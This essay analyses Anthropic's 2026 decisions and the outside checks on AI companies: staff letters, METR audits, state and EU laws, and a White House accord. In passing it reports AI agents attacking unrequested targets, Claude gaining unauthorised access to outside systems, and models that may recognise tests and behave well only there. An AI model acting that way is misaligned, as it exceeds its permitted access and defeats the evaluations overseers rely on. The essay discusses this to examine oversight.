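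If the theory is right, Anthropic should sometimes accept costs that its rivals avoid, and the rivals should later adopt its practices. The benefit must also exceed the harm from faster progress. Amodei once put the chance that AI turns out very badly at 25%, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information. Suppose that this is the risk without Anthropic, that the company's presence raises it by a fraction *f* through faster progress, and that the practices it spreads then cut it by a fraction *c*. The risk becomes

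25% × (1 + f) × (1 − c),

which is below 25% only if c > f/(1 + f). If faster progress raises the risk by a fifth, better practices must cut it by more than a sixth. Nobody has measured either number.

The early record was mixed. OpenAI published a safety policy three months after Anthropic did, which fits the theory. But in February 2026, competition led Anthropic to give up its own promise to pause.

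### Refusing the Defense Department's terms

Anthropic was already a military supplier when the dispute began. On 26 February, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Military and intelligence agencies used Claude for analysis, planning and cyber operations. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

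Anthropic's contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. After months of talks, the department demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" and remove its safeguards in both areas. Shortly before a deadline of Friday 27 February, the department sent new contract language, which Anthropic said made "virtually no progress" on either use, according to Fortune (2026).

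Amodei opposed mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democracy, even where it is legal. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly because he thought current AI was not reliable enough to control them. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and he offered to help make the AI more reliable.

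The Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since they imply that Claude is both dangerous and essential. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede", but promised a smooth handover if the department chose another supplier. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon called him a liar with a god complex. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the department applied the supply chain label, and Anthropic went to court.

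The public evidence suggests that Amodei made the decision. He signed the statement, and some investors complained to The Information that he would not listen even to experienced technology executives about the clash. One investor said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. A headline on Parallax, the AI-written blog, credited the refusal to three of Anthropic's trustees, but Amodei's statement does not mention the trust having any role.

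The contract itself was worth at most $200 million, or about 2% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the end of 2025, even if the department had spent it all in one year. The supply chain label was a much bigger threat because it could drive away other companies that work for the military. Anthropic accepted that risk, but it avoided the cost of leaving military work altogether and still offered to serve the department on its own terms.

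Anthropic also gained from its refusal. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store in the following days, according to an Axios report cited in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Refusing an unpopular demand may also have helped the company keep staff who joined for ethical reasons. But it could not have counted on these gains when it answered the threats, and free downloads do little to make up for lost contracts.

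On the four-part test, this is one of the strongest cases that a founder's beliefs changed a decision. The limits were in the contract before the dispute, Amodei had the authority, and some of his investors wanted him to act differently. However, the belief is partly about democracy, and the decision restricted one customer's use of a model without slowing the development of any model.

It is less clear that the refusal led rivals to raise their safety standards. On the day of Amodei's statement, more than 100 Google workers asked their company's chief scientist for similar limits on the military's use of Gemini, Google's model. This is the kind of staff pressure Amodei describes, but the request does not show that Google changed its policy. The department had also said it would contract only with companies that accepted its terms, so a rival could take Anthropic's place by accepting them.

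Relations with the government have since been uneven. By June, Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define. The department later lifted the restrictions. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that in October Anthropic still listed the Pentagon among the risks to its business.

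### Limiting access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. The company published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published such an account without putting the model on general sale.

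Access went to Project Glasswing, a group that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Amazon and Anthropic gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to people who maintain open-source software, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). These organisations could repair their code before attackers had a comparable tool.

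Suppose a defender needs 30 days to repair a flaw after finding it, and an attacker needs five days to exploit the same flaw. If both get the model on the same day, the software is open to attack for 25 days. Giving the defender the model at least 25 days earlier closes that gap. The benefit depends on attackers not getting the model early, and the plan partly failed to prevent that. An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a sceptical essay on a personal blog.

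Anthropic could not simply add filters and sell the model to everyone. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, to its knowledge, nobody had yet developed strong enough safeguards. A filter that stops someone robbing a bank may also stop an engineer repairing the bank's software, because both can make the same request. Meanwhile, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

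Anthropic made the wider release through a separate line of models called Fable. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, except that Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in dangerous areas. Customers were using Fable by the third quarter of 2026, so the public waited less than six months for abilities of this kind. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos itself.

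Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for those months. It also offered Glasswing members $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, according to WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models. The free use cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because its prices to customers include a profit. Members who used up their credits paid $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much.

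Commercial motives could account for part of this. A model that expensive probably needed a lot of computing power, which would have made a general launch difficult anyway. The announcement also advertised Anthropic's technical lead, and many Glasswing members were the kind of large customer it wanted. Its revenue grew quickly throughout the year despite the restraint. Still, Anthropic could have sold the model to any company willing to pay $125. A shortage of chips does not easily explain why it chose buyers by their role in protecting software.

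The founders had long held the relevant belief. Tech Trenches credits the decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 to Jack Clark's policy team at OpenAI rather than to Amodei. The published accounts of Mythos do not identify which of Anthropic's leaders proposed its limited release, so that release is better evidence about the founders as a group than about Amodei.

Anthropic's sacrifice over Mythos was also more visible than the one in 2022, when few outsiders knew that it had a chatbot to withhold. Four months later, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because the model could carry out cyberattacks. This fits the race to the top, but OpenAI also had its own safety policy and had just dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face, either of which could have led it to slow the release without Anthropic's example.

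### Calling for a slowdown and selling shares

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems able to build their own successors might make humans more likely to lose control. The company supported a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions, Fortune (2026) reported. It argued that a pause by one company would merely change who leads. It added that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (Quartz, 2026), so each side would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

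In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

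He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how an advanced AI might deceive people. With current models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
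3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is an argument for coordination, but it also shows how little the rest of the plan would weaken Anthropic's position relative to its rivals, since the leading company keeps its lead if every company slows by the same amount.

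The media scholar Dave Karpf thought Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but argued that every proposal benefited Amodei's company, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubted that the evaluators would stay independent, because he expected them to apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earned a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earned. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop. Bank supervisors also work inside banks, but a government sends them and can impose fines.

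Sam Altman and Elon Musk both backed Amodei's call, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Later in September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators. This is probably the best evidence from 2026 for the race to the top, because Anthropic had acted first and without conditions. But the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed politicians and companies at the same time, so some of them might have reached the same idea on their own.

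Six weeks after the essay, Anthropic filed its share prospectus. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of its 335 pages (28%) were about risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus. One risk was that Anthropic's models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Anthropic also told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

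Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that, apart from the embedded evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. He thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Lawyers write a prospectus partly to prevent lawsuits, so it is a poor guide to what founders believe. It is a better guide to what they expect the company to do, because investors can sue over false statements.

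Before the company filed, Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety laws, had publicly listed nine of Anthropic's actions that seemed inconsistent with its warnings. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, the weaker safety policy, and a draft bill for Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Anthropic had also told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as a result of misconfiguration, and later retreated from that account.

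Amodei answered by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made in the past year. Besides Mythos and the Pentagon dispute, he named support for California's AI safety law, strict filters on biology questions, a refusal to sell to Chinese companies, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a charitable fund. In his February statement, he had said Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue from firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He defended the computing deals and the automation of research as ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill and the letter to Congress better.

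Mowshowitz agreed that the items on Amodei's list had been expensive, but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to make those choices. Most of Amodei's examples limit who may use Anthropic's models or what they may do with them, while most of Calvin's concern how fast Anthropic builds the next one. A company can strictly limit the use of its current models while still racing to build new ones.

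Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. Eleven days later, Amodei announced the company's first unilateral step to slow its own progress. It had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to work such as alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Products already on sale were unaffected.

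Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days at every leading company.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives the following median figures for the waiting periods.

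| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up by Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thought the model behind this estimate put the figure slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company starts the postponed run with better methods and makes up most of the lost time. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new AI model. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the six-week delay, the most publicised measure, was the least important.

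Anthropic made a modest sacrifice. The 100 employees are about 2% of its staff, though they are among the hardest to replace. The company did not stop its research, cancel its computing contracts or postpone its share sale. Because it announced the delay after the listing, it did not have to sell shares while investors worried about a late model. Another, kinder explanation for the timing is that the founders' voting control took effect with the listing and made them safer from shareholders who might object.

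### The break with the safety community

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from a loose community of researchers and policy experts who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. Many were also effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In the months before the listing, prominent figures in the safety community openly turned against the company.

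Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew considered the company "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that it had tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. The spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

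On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September.

Adler's accusation makes sense if the danger comes from the first AI that can improve itself without human control. The company closest to building one would then be the most dangerous, however sincere its leaders are, and even if it has published more about its risks than most of its rivals, as Anthropic has. Adler was reporting other people's opinions and didn't say how many people held them, so his remark shows that the view exists but not how common it is.

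Amodei had been distancing himself from part of the community for some time. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism", meaning thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way. He complained that some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He also praised others who had thought soberly about the risks for years. By September he was asking for a slowdown himself, though he still rejected a pause.

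The remaining disagreement is largely about how hard the problem is. Amodei thinks that good choices can make the risks "very small", and that an extra year or two would help a great deal. Lifland thinks that learning to make a superintelligent AI safe will take many years, longer than America's lead over China, so slowing down in America alone could not be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international agreement. Someone who shares Amodei's estimate can reasonably regard Anthropic's measures as a useful start, but they hardly matter if Lifland is right.

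### Whether leaving the race would make things worse

Critics accuse Anthropic's founders of using their fear of an AI race to justify joining it. Some say the harm began at OpenAI, where several of the founders helped scale up the GPT models before starting a competitor. They argue that each step brought dangerous AI closer by more than the founders' safety research could make up for. The physicist Max Tegmark told Axios that AI companies had created the race by stalling regulation for years, and that they now say they have no choice because of it.

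The theory is also hard to prove wrong from inside the company, because it can justify both holding a model back, which sets an example, and releasing one, which keeps Anthropic in a position to set examples. Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI came to seem impossible has no stated test, so outsiders cannot tell how close Anthropic is to that point.

The founders' best answer is that if they left, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies would still be building AI. Anthropic's customers and many of its researchers would move to those companies. Without Anthropic, nobody would have refused the Pentagon's terms in February, or at least not as publicly, and the next company to build a model like Mythos might have sold it to everyone. Tegmark's accusation also fits Anthropic less well than some of its rivals, because Anthropic supported California's law when AI regulation was politically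 unpopular. Amodei also publicly fought a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, although the draft bill that Anthropic later shared with Congress would have weakened state laws.

This answers the demand that Anthropic close better than it answers the demand that Anthropic stop trying to lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a company racing towards superintelligence to spread good practices encourages its rivals both to adopt those practices and to race towards superintelligence themselves. He adds that the company could spread the practices from second place.

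Suppose, using invented figures in the earlier formula, that as the leader Anthropic raises the 25% risk by 20% through faster progress and then cuts it by 15% through better practices. The risk becomes 25.5%, slightly worse than if the company did not exist. In second place, it might raise the risk by only 5% and cut it by 10%, which gives 23.6%. But if leading gave it enough influence to cut the risk by 25%, the result would be 22.5%, and Amodei would be right to stay in front. The answer depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling slightly behind.

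Anthropic's leaders have given different answers on whether a company must be in the lead to do safety well. After the White House accord, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". This was one of the remarks on Calvin's list that Amodei said the company could have handled better. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not the leader.

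## 2024 to 2026: staff warnings, outside audits and laws as checks

Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026 without an outside order, and nobody outside the company could have stopped its leaders from ending the delay early. Outsiders usually learn about such decisions only when an employee speaks out, an auditor examines the company or a law requires disclosure. How much each of these checks restrains a company's leaders depends on what outsiders can see, what they can stop and who can remove the check.

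### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI could stop many of its former employees from voicing warnings about the company. People who left had to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported this in Vox on 17 May, three days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring without signing it, estimated that he had put about 85% of his family's wealth at risk.

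Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI promised not to take back vested equity and released former employees from their promises not to disparage it, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

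Some of Anthropic's own severance agreements had included a promise not to criticise the company. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that Anthropic was removing these promises and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

### Two open letters

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried them were legal. They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

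OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and in 2025 California wrote some of the signers' requests into law. The letter probably helped, but so did the scandal over the exit agreements a few weeks before it.

In 2024 staff had asked their employers for permission to speak, but in the next large letter they asked a government to restrain those employers. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

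Dario Amodei gave his September essay calling for a slowdown almost the same phrase as its title. The White House reached its accord with six companies later that month, but none of the commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI, so the signers had not got what they asked for. They also had much less bargaining power than OpenAI's staff in 2023. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, they would have made up only about an eighth of the two companies' employees, and they were not threatening to leave.

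### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic over unsafe development practices and a tendency to underestimate what AI can do, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Mills reported that he had given up his equity to leave. That makes his warning a costly signal, since he would have been richer if he had stayed quietly until the share sale two months later.

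Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). A serving manager could apparently admit this in public, something OpenAI's former employees could not safely have done in early 2024. *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (Egypt Independent, 2026) describes a flood of messages inside Anthropic after Coxon's announcement.

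It is hard to identify a decision that he changed. Amodei called for a slowdown the same month but gave other reasons, and Anthropic went ahead with its listing. Outsiders can learn from a resignation that someone well informed is worried, but that person is no longer inside the company when it makes its next decision.

### What METR saw in October

An outside auditor can keep looking for problems at a company without depending on it for a career. METR, a nonprofit testing organisation, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report in several parts. The October part covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, in settings where it could do great harm.

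Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* entirely on the internal version of the report, and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

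METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a reason that weakens as models become more capable. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

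One reason for doubt is that a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. METR (2026) raised this problem in March, when it reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and questioned how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

Suppose that one model in ten has dangerous hidden aims, and that a safe model passes the tests 95% of the time. If a dangerous model passes only 20% of the time, the chance that a model which has passed is dangerous is

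(0.1 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%.

If dangerous models recognise the tests and pass 80% of the time, a model that passes still has about an 8.6% chance of being dangerous, only slightly below the 10% chance before testing. A company whose models don't recognise the tests would also report a pass, so an outsider can't tell from the result alone whether the models recognised the tests.

In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low. The new rating is closer to METR's more cautious view, although more capable models would also explain the increase.

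### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or rivals, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

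Anthropic can still remove confidential information, which turned out to matter a great deal in November.

| | October review of misalignment | November assessment of automated research |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal Risk Report | The internal report and extensive other private data |
| What Anthropic could remove | Anything, or the whole review | Non-public information |
| What it removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
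| METR's view of catastrophic risk | Probably low | Low, but Anthropic's warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic deleted material from the report, saying it could have helped other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made deletions, and it described the important deletions where it could. Deeper access probably improved METR's judgement, but readers could check less of it and had to trust METR more.

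Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the new terms, that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the people it examines, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

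The rule against a veto answers part of this criticism, since a company that cannot suppress a finding has less to gain from friendly evaluators. The other complaints remain. There are six evaluators for a company of 5,300 people, or one for about every 880 employees. They can publish an objection to a release but cannot stop the release, and Anthropic can end the arrangement, although dismissing a critical auditor would attract attention. Amodei's proposed legislation would remove that choice by making outside testing compulsory.

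### Duties under American and European law

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. The framework must explain how the company uses its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how it makes sure staff follow the rules. The company must follow its framework and, within 30 days of any important change, publish the new version and its reasons. It must also send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

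Suppose a tester at the company that built Heron, the imaginary model, has good reason to think Heron poses a catastrophic danger. The company may not forbid or punish a report to California's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to a manager who can investigate. It must also provide an anonymous way to report, update the tester each month on the investigation, and brief its officers and directors on such reports at least every three months. If the tester accuses the chief executive, the company must leave the chief executive out of that briefing.

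In 2023, OpenAI's outside directors had no such channel and relied on managers and chance encounters to learn about safety approvals. But three months is a long time if Heron goes on sale next week. The protection does not cover a tester who goes to a journalist. It covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing these risks, so an engineer in another department may have to rely on weaker general laws.

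New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Legislators first passed a version that would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's. The act sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee AI developers.

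The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show how they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. The safety chapter requires a company to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level, including oversight by its board or a similar body. Before releasing a model, the company must send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable, and in most cases it must bring in outside evaluators. It also promises not to retaliate against workers who give the AI Office information about severe risks, and to remind staff of its whistleblower policy every year.

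| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Code voluntary; AI Act enforceable against these models since August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| New protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who handle severe risks | No | Yes, in the code and in EU whistleblower law |
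| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can officials withdraw a dangerous model? | Not under this law | Not under this law | Yes |

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. At that rate, 3% of a year's revenue would have been about $2 billion. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which makes it the only one of these authorities with a general power over release decisions. However, California's attorney general secured a committee with a similar power at OpenAI through a 2025 agreement with the company. The Commission may be slow to use its power. Its inquiry into Grok's sexualised images, under a different law, was still open after almost a year.

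California's law has another weakness: each company writes the framework it must obey. Because a company can be fined for breaking its commitments, it has a reason to commit to less. Mowshowitz recounts Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic had created a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its safety policy and had no binding rules on using models inside the company. Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

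### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The companies promised internal safety controls, teams to monitor those controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards, but the accord gave no dates for doing so.

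On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review whether it is complying.

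All of this is voluntary, including the deadlines, and the auditors have no binding date for finishing their work. The accord gives neither the auditor nor the government the power to stop a release, and a company can leave without breaking a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

The accord requires little change from some signers. Anthropic already had outside evaluators and a board committee on safety, and OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release. An audit could reveal more at xAI, which had a tiny safety team in 2025. But Musk and Zuckerberg control the boards that would receive the audits at SpaceX and Meta, so either founder could learn of a serious problem without being obliged to fix it.

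### Whether disclosure changes decisions

Sceptics object that these checks only record decisions that the same few people would have made anyway. Plenty of evidence supports them. METR called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate in October, but Anthropic still sold its shares in November. When Coxon resigned, his former colleagues kept working. Outsiders may not even get a good record, because companies are "not required to make very much public", as the legal scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker.

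Defenders reply that people decide differently when they expect others to find out. OpenAI, for example, retreated on its exit agreements a few days after Piper's article appeared on 17 May 2024, although no law had changed. Preparing for an audit can also reveal problems to the company itself. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, while collecting material for METR in August 2026, Anthropic found a set of test records that its own search had missed, and that these led it to another case of Claude gaining unauthorised access to an outside system.

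On this view, the size of the fine matters less than the chance of exposure. Suppose that releasing a risky model a month early would earn a company $500 million, but that it would lose $4 billion from lawsuits and departing customers if people learned that its leaders had ignored a warning. Leaders who cared only about money would wait if the chance of exposure was above 12.5% (500/4,000). If a whistleblower channel and an auditor raised that chance from 5% to 30%, the leaders would wait, even though neither the channel nor the auditor could forbid the release. Adding a $1 million fine to the $4 billion loss would barely change the 12.5% threshold.

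This works only if the public cares about what it learns and leaders care how the public reacts. A founder who sincerely believes that an early release is safer will publish the warning and release the model anyway, and a founder with a majority of votes can wait for the anger to pass. Voluntary disclosure also gives critics material to use against the companies that disclose, while quieter rivals avoid that criticism. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with revealing problems it did not have to disclose, including agents that had run without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources. Laws that require the same disclosures from every developer would remove the advantage of staying silent.
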